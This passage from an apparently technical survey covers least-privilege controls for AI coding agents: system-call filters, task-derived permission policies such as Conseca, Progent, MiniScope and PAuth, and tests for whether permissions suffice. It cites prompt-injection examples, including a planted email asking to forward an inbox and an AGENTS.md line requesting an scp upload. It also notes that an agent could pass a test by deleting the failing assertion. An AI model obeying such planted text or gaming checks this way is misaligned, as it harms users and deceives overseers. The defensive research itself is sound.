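For an agent, it therefore matters which process has the filter. Suppose the harness in the example task starts `pytest` in a new process, and that process installs a filter that refuses internet sockets. The filter disappears when the tests end. The harness never had it, so it can start `pip install` in another process with a more permissive filter. If the harness had filtered itself at the start, none of its later commands could have opened an internet connection until the user restarted the harness. The same would happen if the harness ran every command in one filtered shell.

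### Separate filters for start-up and later phases

Many servers need more system calls while starting than afterwards. A web server may read its configuration, open a port and start worker processes, then only answer requests. Because each added filter can only tighten the restrictions, the server can start with a broad filter and add a narrower one after start-up.

SysPart (Rajagopalan et al.) automatically finds when to install the second filter. It first lists the loops in the server's compiled code. It then runs the server with a simple workload and picks, for each thread, the outermost loop in which the thread spends most of its time, which is normally the loop that handles requests. SysPart uses static analysis to determine which system calls the program can reach from that loop, and inserts the filter just before the loop begins.

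Rajagopalan and colleagues tested SysPart on six servers. On average, it allowed 8.33% more system calls than a leading method that needs the source code. Its filters stopped between 54% and 79% of the exploit payloads tested, depending on the server. The researchers give every worker thread its own filter because an attacker in a filtered thread might otherwise use an unfiltered one to make a forbidden call.

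SysComb, published in August 2026, allows more than two phases. A developer names the functions where each new phase begins, and the system traces the calls made in each phase. It enforces the filters with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checked programs inside the kernel, so the application doesn't have to be changed.

Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the calls that the program makes in phase *i* of *n*. If the program passes through the phases in order and filters can only tighten, the filter for phase *i* has to allow

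*F*<sub>i</sub> = *C*<sub>i</sub> ∪ *C*<sub>i+1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *C*<sub>n</sub>.

SysComb offers this arrangement, but it also has a mode where *F*<sub>i</sub> = *C*<sub>i</sub>, so a later phase can regain a call that an earlier one lacked. This mode doesn't use seccomp, so the rule for seccomp filters doesn't apply. To stop an attacker from jumping to a phase with a convenient filter, SysComb allows only the phase changes it recorded while tracing.

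Rossi and colleagues tested nine servers and compared each phase's filter with a single filter for the whole run. While the servers waited for connections, filters that could only tighten allowed 12% fewer calls on average, and filters that could also loosen allowed 48% fewer. While the servers handled requests, the reductions were 21% and 22%. Much of the advantage of loosening therefore came while servers weren't processing client data. The filters for handling requests protected better than a single filter against 17 of 45 kernel vulnerabilities.

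Neither system suits a coding agent well. An agent has no single main loop whose calls a developer can determine in advance, and in the example it needs the network only after the first test run. SysComb is also hard to use with interpreted languages such as Python, because it recognises phases by functions in the compiled program, and for a script that program is the interpreter. The developer would have to know how the interpreter's internal functions relate to the script. For agents, it is simpler to start each command in a new process with a suitable filter.

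### The filter for an agent that can run any program

If an agent may run several programs from one filtered shell, the filter has to allow every call that any of them needs. The table below shows how such a filter grows, using simplified profiles. Real ones contain dozens of calls.

| Program the agent runs | Some of its system calls | Calls new to the filter | Total in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
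| `pytest` | `openat`, `read`, `write`, `mmap`, `clone`, `execve` | All six | 6 |
| `pip install` | `openat`, `read`, `write`, `mmap`, `socket`, `connect`, `rename` | `socket`, `connect`, `rename` | 9 |
| A local web server for a test | `openat`, `read`, `write`, `socket`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept4` | `bind`, `listen`, `accept4` | 12 |
| A Node.js script | `openat`, `read`, `write`, `mmap`, `epoll_create1`, `epoll_ctl`, `eventfd2` | `epoll_create1`, `epoll_ctl`, `eventfd2` | 15 |
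| `strace`, to examine a crash | `openat`, `read`, `write`, `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv` | `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv` | 17 |

No program in the table needs more than 7 of the 17 calls, but each can use all 17. Code in a malicious package could therefore use `ptrace` to inspect other processes just because the agent might later want to debug something.

BusyBox, a real program with almost 400 tools, shows the same growth. The ten tools in Chestnut's test needed between 3 and 25 system calls each by the compiler method, while BusyBox as a whole needed 163. A developer's machine has many more programs, and larger ones.

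Interpreters make the problem worse. Static analysis of the Python interpreter finds the calls in its own code and libraries, but a script can load a compiled extension that makes any other call. A trace records only the calls made by the scripts that ran. DeMarinis and colleagues say their tool is not meant for command-line interpreters or other programs that run arbitrary scripts.

Both *sysfilter* and Chestnut also assume that the program's developers are honest and that an attacker can only exploit their mistakes. Under that assumption, the calls in the code are a fair guide to what the program should be allowed to do. But an agent may run a package that an attacker wrote, and a filter derived from that package would allow the calls that the attack needs.

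A filter for a general-purpose shell can still block calls that ordinary development does not need, including some dangerous ones that few programs can make. In the survey of about 30,000 Debian programs, only 127 could reach `ptrace`, and 35 could reach `bpf`, which loads code into the kernel. Blocking these calls will occasionally stop a debugger or a performance tool, but nearly everything else should work.

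### A denylist and an allowlist for coding agents

*ai-jail 0.9.0*, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, uses a denylist. On x86-64 it blocks 43 system calls and allows all others, and a stricter "lockdown" mode blocks 48. According to comments in its source code, agents run compilers, language runtimes and tools "whose syscall needs are unpredictable", so an allowlist would risk breaking them.

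The blocked calls include those that load kernel modules, mount file systems, inspect other processes' memory or change the system clock. They also include the three calls of io_uring, an interface that lets a program queue operations for the kernel. A seccomp filter checks the call that submits the queue but not the operations in it, so a program could use io_uring to bypass a ban on the ordinary calls.

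The list in *ai-jail 0.9.0* has at least one gap. It blocks `adjtimex`, which adjusts the system clock, but not `clock_adjtime`, which can do the same and which Docker leaves off its default allowlist for containers. The gap is probably harmless here, because Linux also requires a special privilege to change the clock. A more general problem, as Rossi and colleagues point out, is that an existing denylist does not block system calls that Linux introduces later. The list in ai-jail includes mount calls, for example. Linux 5.2 introduced a second set of these, and a list that named only the old ones would have let a process mount file systems with the new ones.

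GitHub's gh-aw-firewall, which runs agents in a container behind a network proxy, first filtered system calls with a denylist. On 10 March 2026, *Daily Security Review and Threat Modeling* (2026), a review in the project's repository, found that this filter was weaker than Docker's default, which allows only listed calls and blocks around 44. Three days later, the project merged *feat(docker): switch seccomp profile to deny-by-default* (Mossaka, 2026). The new filter allows about 340 calls and returns an error for all others.

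The list is long because it has to support `git`, `npm`, `curl`, Python, Java, Rust, Go and other development tools. For comparison, Linux 5.5 had 347 calls in total on x86-64, and later versions have more. In everyday use, Mossaka's allowlist and ai-jail's denylist probably behave similarly. But if a call is on neither list, the denylist allows it, which may help an attacker, while the allowlist blocks it, which may break a tool.

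Mossaka added 12 tests of the filter file, which check, for example, that the list contains essential calls and no duplicates. These tests cannot show that a real program works. The project's automated builds are better evidence, and they passed for 18 small projects in eight programming environments, including Node.js, Java and Rust. Python was not among the eight, so someone with the example task would still want to run `pytest` and `pip install` under the filter.

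The new allowlist includes `mount` and `chroot` because the container uses them during set-up, when the filter is already active. An agent should need neither, and the container gives up the privileges they normally require before the agent's code starts. This is the same start-up problem that the web servers had, and a second filter added after set-up could remove both calls.

The error a filter returns for a blocked call can matter as much as which calls it blocks. When `clone3` is unavailable, glibc falls back to `clone`, but only if the error indicates that the call does not exist. If the filter returns "Operation not permitted" instead, glibc does not try `clone`, and multithreaded programs stop working. *ai-jail 0.9.0* always returns "Operation not permitted", so it allows `clone3` and relies on the rest of its sandbox to contain it.

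### What such a filter protects

A filter for a general-purpose shell protects mainly the kernel. Each blocked call makes some kernel code unreachable, so an attacker can't exploit bugs in that code. This is most useful for rarely used calls. For instance, a malicious package can't exploit a vulnerability in `bpf` or `ptrace` if the filter refuses both. But the filter can't help when the bug is in a call that every program needs. One of the vulnerabilities in SysComb's test was exploitable through `write`, which all nine servers need, so none of their filters blocked it.

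The filter also helps to keep the sandbox's file and network rules in force by blocking calls that could bypass them. A process could get around file limits that depend on mounts if it could rearrange those mounts, and `ptrace` might let it take control of a process outside the limits.

A system-call filter does very little to protect the user's files and data, because it can't tell one file or host from another. Canella and colleagues note that if the filter allows opening and writing files, an attacker who takes over a privileged program can still add a login key to the machine. In the example task, a malicious package could steal an access token and send it out using the same system calls as an ordinary `pip install`.

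## Deriving tool, file and network permissions from the task

Rules on tools, paths and hosts can make distinctions that a system-call filter cannot, but they depend much more on the task. The agent has no fixed code to derive them from, so several recent designs have a language model derive them from the user's request, which is available before the run.

### From a request to rules

The designs differ in detail, but the common procedure is roughly this:

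1. The user makes a request. The system adds context that it trusts, such as the user's name, the date and the documentation of the available tools.
2. A language model writes rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.
3. The user or an administrator may review the rules.
4. The agent starts work. Before each tool call runs, ordinary code compares it with the rules and refuses any call they do not allow.

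Step 4 doesn't use a language model, so text planted in an email can't change the result of the comparison, though it may still influence what the agent tries to do.

Rules on arguments are most precise when each argument has a narrow meaning, as in an email tool that takes a sender, a recipient and a subject. A coding agent's shell tool takes a single string that can contain a whole program, so a rule on that string has all the weaknesses of command-text rules. For a coding agent, the model should therefore output mostly sandbox settings, such as writable directories and allowed hosts.

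Surapani and colleagues would also apply least privilege to how much data a tool returns to the model, and to the permissions an agent passes on when it delegates work to another agent.

### Why the rule writer must not read untrusted text

If the model that writes the rules reads an attacker's text, it may follow instructions in that text to write broader rules, which the code in step 4 would then enforce.

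*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) shows the danger of letting untrusted text set an agent's permissions. The system it describes hides risky tools from the agent until a trusted step has authorised their use. For instance, an agent that has to send an email doesn't see the sending tool until the recipient has passed a check. Only the user's confirmation or verified data, such as an email's metadata, can authorise a tool. In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, the system stopped all planted instructions that aimed at hidden high-risk tools, but the defence collapsed when they let planted text set the authorisation.

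It is not always obvious which text is safe. The prototype of Conseca, the system presented in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), trusts file and directory names. That may be reasonable for a user's own documents, but in a repository downloaded from the internet, strangers chose the names, and a file name can contain an instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that email addresses can also be long enough to contain one.

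A rule writer that can't see untrusted text can't predict which actions will depend on that text. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The rule writer can't read the email, so it must either allow many actions in advance or block some that the manager asked for.

The Python example has the same difficulty. The evidence that the test needs a newer library is in the test output and the library's changelog, and outsiders may have written parts of both. Given just the request to fix `tests/test_export.py`, even a perfect model could predict only that such repairs sometimes involve a new dependency.

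### Conseca: one policy for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian, who work at Google, built their prototype for an agent that manages files and email on a Linux machine. In one example, Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. The model gets her request, her username, the list of email addresses and a few sample policies. In words, the rules it writes are:

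```
send_email:    allow if the sender contains "alice"
               and the recipient contains "@work.com"
               and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email:  never allow
```

Each rule comes with a reason in plain English. If Conseca refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

This example also shows how a plausible rule can go wrong. The stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the rule accepts any address containing `@work.com`, including one at `work.com.attacker.net`. It would also block a reply to an urgent email if the subject line lacked the word "urgent". Someone who reviewed only the reasons would miss both problems. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, or perhaps automated tools, to check that reasons and rules agree, and they suggest a simpler rule language for future versions.

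The evaluation ran the prototype five times on each of 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email. The baselines were an agent with no policy, one with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and one with a fixed policy that refused every action that changed anything. The evaluation also included a planted email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee.

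| Policy | Average tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permissive | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, restrictive | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed about as many tasks as the permissive policy and blocked forwarding that the permissive policy allowed. The restrictive policy's score of zero is not very informative, since every task required the agent to write something. Under both Conseca and the permissive policy, some tasks failed because the policy refused a step that was not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file, and the agent did not find another way.

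Conseca did allow the forwarding when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. That may have been correct, but the rules provided no way to check whether the employee was entitled to the messages.

This was a small test from 2025, and both the agent and the rule writer used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. A current agent would probably recover from more refusals. The comparison is better evidence that the approach can work than of how many tasks it would cause an agent to fail today.

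### Progent: rules that change during the run

Conseca writes its policy once per request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. A Progent rule names a tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match a text pattern. A call goes ahead only if

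- no "forbid" rule matches it, and
- at least one "allow" rule matches it.

When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message so that the agent can continue. An organisation can also add permanent rules, and a policy written for a single task can't allow a call that these rules forbid.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, Progent proceeds as follows:

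1. A model reads the request and the call, but not the result, and decides whether the result could justify a change to the policy.
2. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy, *P*′, to replace the current one, *P*.
3. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that *P* allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy takes effect automatically.
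4. Otherwise, the new policy needs approval. This applies even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to send a summary of the user's recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools that read email and send Slack messages. This addition requires approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, and this change takes effect without approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose adding the email-sending tool, the solver detects that the change would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse it.

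The solver cannot determine whether an expansion of permissions is legitimate. The request for a Slack summary and the request to forward the inbox both arrived by email, so the approver has to tell them apart. Progent guarantees only that the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. In the 2026 version of their paper, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

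Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so these low attack rates show how well the model wrote and revised the policies, not how much protection the solver provides. On AgentDojo, the first policy without later revisions reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. Automatically refusing all expansions gave the lowest rate of any setting without human review. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

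Only 6% of the proposed revisions were expansions. I expect a larger share in open-ended coding, where new needs come up often. The AgentDojo setup also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so the agent never had to request them.

The main tests of Progent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models are better at resisting planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it.

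The evidence is thinner for coding agents. Shi and colleagues ran OpenHands, a coding agent, on AgentDojo's tasks rather than on coding tasks. They connected it through a proxy, which cannot control tools built into the agent. In a coding agent, these usually include the shell and the file editor. Developers can cover these tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as planted text that gets the agent to book a different but real hotel. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their tests.

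### MiniScope: choosing among a service's own permissions

Many online services already define permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to their account without sharing a password. The user approves one or more scopes, each covering a set of operations such as reading email. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scopes to find a small set of permissions for a task without asking a language model to judge which set is smallest.

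MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy. A scope that supports more tools counts as broader and more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in it. It treats this as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each choice is a whole number. A simple version of such a problem is

minimise Σ<sub>s</sub> *w*<sub>s</sub>*x*<sub>s</sub>

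subject to Σ<sub>s covers c</sub> *x*<sub>s</sub> ≥ 1 for every call *c* in the plan.

Here *x*<sub>s</sub> is 1 if the agent receives scope *s* and 0 if not, and *w*<sub>s</sub> is the scope's weight. Suppose an email service has a "read" scope with two tools, a "compose" scope with two others, and a "full" scope with all six tools. The plan is to read a message and save a draft. If each scope's weight is its number of tools, "read" and "compose" have a total weight of 4 and "full" has a weight of 6, so the solver selects the pair.

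With MiniScope, the agent starts without permissions, and the user approves each addition. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials and forwards only calls that the approved scopes cover. Zhu and colleagues tested it with synthetic requests for ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and it added at most 7% to the running time. It also helped them identify six real connectors with more permissions than they needed.

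However, the plan comes from the agent, which may already have read an attacker's text. If that text adds "delete all emails" to the plan, the solver finds the smallest set of scopes that allows deletion, and the user has to notice the problem. Once the user approves a scope, the agent can also make any call within it, so an agent given permission to send one email can send a thousand.

Sometimes no single smallest set exists. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. To read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either of two scopes:

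- `bigquery` covers 286 operations in 10 services, including operations that change BigQuery data.
- `cloud-platform.read-only` covers 565 operations in 27 services and is Google's read-only option.

Neither the `bigquery` scope nor the read-only scope contains the other. A rule that counts operations selects `bigquery`, but an administrator who fears damage more than disclosure should prefer the read-only scope. Xu found such ties in about 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365, and in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so real workloads may produce different rates.

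Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. An integer program always returns an answer if one exists, but when neither of two sets contains the other, the weights determine which one it returns. Whoever sets the weights should base them on the harm they most want to avoid, for example by giving extra weight to operations that delete or send.

MiniScope suits agents that work with email, calendars and similar services. In the Python example, the important permissions are for local files and a public package index, neither of which has OAuth scopes.

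### PAuth: authorising one operation

An OAuth scope for bank transfers does not specify the amount or the recipient. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that authorises the exact operations a task requires. Suppose a user writes: "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth then works like this:

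1. The user signs the text of the task, and each bank receives a copy.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary code extracts the part that determines the call this bank should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Chase's slice is a payment to the Citi account of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance exceeds $1,000.
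3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, or envelope, that also states which call produced the number.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and passes on the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, computes 1,200 / 4 and accepts the payment.

If the agent asks Chase to pay $301, or to pay someone else, the call doesn't match the slice, so Chase asks the user whether to make that payment. The agent can't change the balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

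Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of them based on AgentDojo, and on 634 adversarial calls that changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls, meaning that it would have asked the user before continuing. With their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 referred to a file or left out a detail, such as the new amount in "update my rent payment". When the researchers added the missing details, all 100 ran without a question.

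The perfect score therefore depends on someone finding those details first. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent find them, highlight what it adds to the task and ask the user to sign the revised text. The user then answers one question at the start instead of several during the run, but still has to check the additions, which may come from an attacker's file.

The adversarial calls tested whether PAuth compares calls with the slices correctly, not whether an attacker could mislead the user into signing a bad task. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. The translation costs an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and each server must do its own.

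PAuth suits tasks whose steps follow from the request, even if some of the values only become known later. It would not work well for open-ended programming. Its restricted Python has no open-ended loops, so it can't express "run the tests and keep changing the code until they pass". If a value has to come from a language model's judgement, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no actual value can match. Almost every edit and command in the Python example would be such a value, so the user would have to answer a question at nearly every step.

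A programming task may still end with a precise operation, such as publishing version 2.1 of a package. PAuth could authorise that one operation if the package index supported PAuth, or if the organisation ran a trusted proxy for the index.

### Predicting permissions for a company's tasks

If a company has a fixed list of permissions, it may not need new rules for every request. A classifier can read the task description and predict which of them the agent needs. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* describes how to grant permissions by task in an existing authorisation system. Agents start with no permissions and may then receive, for example, permission to create tickets in only one project.

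In September 2026, Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested how well a model can make the prediction. The design, which comes from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The user's department may hold the permission.
- A classifier predicts that the task needs it.
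- Company policy does not prohibit its combination with another permission in the set.

The classifier was a small language model with 355 million parameters. Noyan trained it on 500 synthetic office tasks from six departments and tested it on another 100. The list contained 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, each with a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 had a total weight of 31.

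Department limits alone removed 27.9% of this weight on average, and the full system removed 84.4%. But the measure also counts removing permissions that the task needs, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. The full system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of the test tasks.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two requirements for practical use. The classifier should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and its average precision, the share of granted permissions that were necessary, should be at least 90%. No configuration met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission in its standard configuration, but it granted more excess permissions.

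The ban on risky combinations removed nothing further once the classifier had made its selection. Without the classifier, it blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. One rule barred web requests by any agent that could also read uploaded files. Every department could read uploaded files, so the rule stopped tasks that needed only the web. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules during the run instead, when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other. That would avoid nearly all the false denials, though Noyan has not tested it.

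According to Noyan, finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier. Permission to read a database covers both harmless and sensitive tables, and it accounted for a quarter of all excess grants. All the tasks were synthetic and legitimate, so the results don't show how the classifier would respond to a description altered by an attacker. The classifier also makes its prediction before the agent starts, so it would be no more likely than Conseca's rule writer to predict the newer library.

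### Deriving permissions from earlier runs

If agents do the same kind of work repeatedly, an administrator can derive the permissions from logs. The method resembles tracing for system calls:

1. Collect the tool calls, file paths and network hosts from runs that produced correct results.
2. Remove runs that show signs of an attack.
3. Generalise where the exact value doesn't matter. Writes to fifty different files in `tests/` become permission to write in that directory.
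4. Review the list, and first use it only to log what it would have blocked.
5. Enforce it when the false denials have become rare enough.

Deriving permissions from logs suits a job such as a nightly dependency update in one repository, where the agent uses mostly the same commands and hosts each time. Tsai and Bagdasarian make a similar distinction when they compare Conseca with systems that learn normal behaviour from past examples. They expect learned systems to do better on events that follow predictable patterns and contain no natural language, such as system calls, but prefer a language model for new requests in natural language. Logs also have the advantage that no model has to interpret an attacker's text while deriving the rules.

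Logs can easily miss permissions that tasks rarely need. If none of *n* similar runs needed a permission, then with about 95% confidence, at most 3/*n* of such runs need it. For example, after 100 test repairs without a download, up to 3% of future repairs might still require one. The estimate also assumes that future tasks resemble earlier ones, which open-ended work does not guarantee.

A log also records everything an agent used, including anything it didn't need. If earlier agents routinely searched the web before reading the local documentation, an allowlist built from their logs will include web access. A new model may work differently, so the administrator should collect new logs and rebuild the list after a change of model.

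### Is a generated policy only as good as its generator?

Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that a policy depends on how well its generator understands the user's wishes, social norms and the actions a task requires. Reliable enforcement does not help if the rules are wrong. According to a study cited in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), even frontier models both omit necessary permissions and grant unnecessary ones.

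In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) see a paradox in using one language model to protect another, because the protecting model is vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. Conseca's design answers much of this objection for prompt injection, since its rule writer does not read the text in which an attacker would normally plant instructions. The objection still applies where a developer trusts the wrong context, such as the file names in a stranger's repository.

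Isolation doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, like the loose pattern for `@work.com`. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose human review to catch these. They also expect developers to combine generated rules with handwritten ones or user confirmation for risky actions such as unlocking a door.

Sharma and colleagues defend PAuth with a different argument. Because PAuth refuses everything that no rule allows, a translation error will usually block a legitimate call and cause an extra question. A faulty rule would let an attack through only if it matched the attacker's exact amount and account number, which is very unlikely. This argument is convincing for exact values but less so for rules with patterns or directories, where one missing character can allow thousands of unintended calls.

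Surapani and colleagues object that how to divide a task into slices can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for too broad a slice. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They suggest that the agent restate the task and the user confirm it. Their security argument assumes that users read every task carefully before signing it.

Villa and colleagues also criticise Progent's policy revisions, because the model that proposes them reads tool results and may relax the rules if those results contain an attack. They describe a version that relied on two separate prompts to limit this risk. The solver in the 2026 version limits it better because it sends every expansion for approval, whatever the model has read. Shi and colleagues say that Conseca lacks such a check, but Conseca does not widen its policy during a run, so it has no expansions to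 check. Neither system's code can determine whether the first policy was already too broad. Progent's solver can only compare each new policy with the previous one.

All these rules mainly judge one call at a time, which is a harder problem to solve. Villa and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could work out what Conseca allows, then combine harmless-looking actions into an attack. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the gap, giving the example of an agent that floods an inbox with emails that are each permitted. A limit on the number of emails would stop that, but they consider general rules for sequences difficult because an agent's run can be any length. *Trust Is Not a Score* raises a related concern that Progent and MiniScope may permit a call even though the information that justified it is out of date.

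### A starting policy for the example task

For the Python example, the rule writer may use the user's request, the repository's location and the list of tools, but not the repository's contents or any test output. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that follows the same order. Before any repository text or tool output is available, a model predicts the broadest permissions the whole task should need. The host program then checks the prediction and turns it into enforceable limits. If the agent later delegates work, the other agent's permissions must fall within those limits.

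A reasonable policy at that point would be:

```
Tools      allow    read files, edit files, run shell commands
           remove   web tools and all MCP servers
Reading    allow    the repository, Python, installed libraries
                    and the system files that programs need
           refuse   everything else in the home directory
Writing    allow    the repository and one temporary directory
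           refuse   .git, the agent's own settings and the
                    directory that holds the installed libraries
Network    refuse   all connections
Secrets    give no tokens or passwords to the agent's commands
Otherwise  refuse, name the missing permission and let the agent go on
```

Shell commands run inside the sandbox under a system-call filter, so the policy doesn't restrict the text of the commands. The ban on writing to the library directory matters even if that directory is inside the repository, because code in the test could otherwise alter libraries that the developer later uses outside the sandbox.

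The policy lets the agent edit both the tests and the source code because, from the request alone, the mistake could be in either. An agent could abuse this by deleting the failing check, so the developer has to look at the changes.

I would leave `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` out of the initial allowlist. Including them in case the repair needs a new library would avoid an interruption in a few runs, but it would give all the others unnecessary network access, which code in the repository could also use.

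Hardly anything in this policy except the repository's location depends on the particular test, so the developer could write it once, without a language model, and use it for most repairs in the project. Generated rules are more useful for an assistant that handles both email and payments, where each request needs different tools and recipients.

With this policy, the agent can get as far as the changelog, but `pip install` then fails because the agent has neither network access nor permission to change the installed libraries. The error message should name both missing permissions. Otherwise the agent may conclude that the package index is down, or ask for network access only to fail again when `pip` tries to write the files.

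## Checking that a permission set is sufficient and no larger than needed

A completion test runs the agent's task with exactly the permissions on the allowlist and checks the result, which can reveal missing permissions. A removal test can reveal excess permissions by taking some away and rerunning the task.

### Why an allowlist needs both tests

An agent with administrator access to the whole machine passes the completion test on any task it is capable of doing, even if it uses little of that access. An agent with no permissions passes the removal test because there is nothing to remove, but it can't open the failing `pytest` test. A policy for the example task would fail both tests if it let the agent read the whole home directory but left out the temporary directory that `pytest` writes to.

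The completion test depends on how the developer checks the result. In the example, "the failing test now passes" is too weak a check, because the agent can make the test pass offline by removing the new argument from the code or deleting the assertion. The starting policy would then look sufficient. If the developer also tests what the argument is supposed to do, the starting policy fails, which shows that the task needs the newer library.

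Agents can fail for reasons other than a missing permission, so it helps to compare restricted runs with several runs of the same task under broad permissions in a disposable copy of the environment. If the agent succeeds in nine of ten broad runs but only three of ten restricted ones, the restrictions are probably causing the failures, whereas three of ten in both cases suggests another cause. A tester can also replay a known solution under the restrictions, as *Permission Denied* (2026) does to check that its benchmark tasks remain solvable. A successful replay shows that the task is possible with those permissions, but the agent may choose a route that needs different ones.

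### AuthBench: can a model write a policy that passes?

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic terminal tasks that tests whether models can work out the right permissions themselves. (It is unrelated to the AuthBench that Sharma and colleagues used for PAuth.) The model receives the instruction and the terminal environment, and writes a policy that specifies which files the agent may read, write and execute.

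Each task in the benchmark has human-reviewed permission labels, and programs that check whether the agent completed the task and whether an attack succeeded. The labels and the programs catch different mistakes. A policy may expose a private file that no attack in the benchmark targets, and only a comparison with the labels would reveal this. A policy may also differ from the labels but still let the agent finish the task in another way, which the programs would show.

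Frontier models often wrote policies that left out permissions needed by the chain of programs a command invokes, while granting others that were unused or sensitive. Making such a policy stricter or looser overall would fix one mistake and worsen the other. More reasoning before answering did not help. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, so some reliably wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight policies that broke the task.

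Yan and colleagues suspect that a single answer has to do too much, because the model must find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one at the same time. They therefore split the work:

1. The model simulates the task from beginning to end and writes a policy meant to cover everything the task might need.
2. It then goes through the policy entry by entry, and checks whether the task gives a reason for the permission and whether the file is sensitive.

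This raised the success rate on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models whose policies had tended to be too tight, and it reduced the success of attacks for every model tested. The gain makes sense because the first step adds permissions those models used to leave out. Since 15.8% is the best result and not the average, other models may gain much less.

The method would help with parts of the example task that a hasty author forgets, such as the temporary directory. It could also reveal the need for a newer library if the model examined the installed version and its changelog. But then, before setting the permissions, the model would be reading text that outsiders may have written, which Conseca's design avoids. AuthBench's policies also cover only files, so even a good one would not specify which network hosts to allow.

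### Aletheia: removing one permission at a time

Many repositories contain instruction files for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, with the project's conventions and build commands. An attacker who can edit such a file can add requests for access that the work doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detects these requests with a removal test.

In their example, a developer asks the agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The repository's instruction file adds that the agent must first upload `artifact.tar` to another machine with the copying program `scp`. Aletheia then works as follows:

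1. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. The upload becomes three: read the archive, run `scp` and connect to the other machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, plus a fixed baseline that includes editing the source code. Functional tests check the renamed function.
3. Aletheia restores the project, removes one of the three permissions and runs the agent again. It leaves the upload instruction in the file, so the agent's permissions are the only thing that changes.
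4. The same functional tests check the new result.
5. Aletheia puts the permission back and repeats steps 3 and 4 with the next one.

Let *C* be the full configuration, *C*<sup>−p</sup> the configuration without permission *p*, and *A*(*C*) the set of operations that *C* allows. Aletheia calls *p* unnecessary if the results of both runs pass the tests and

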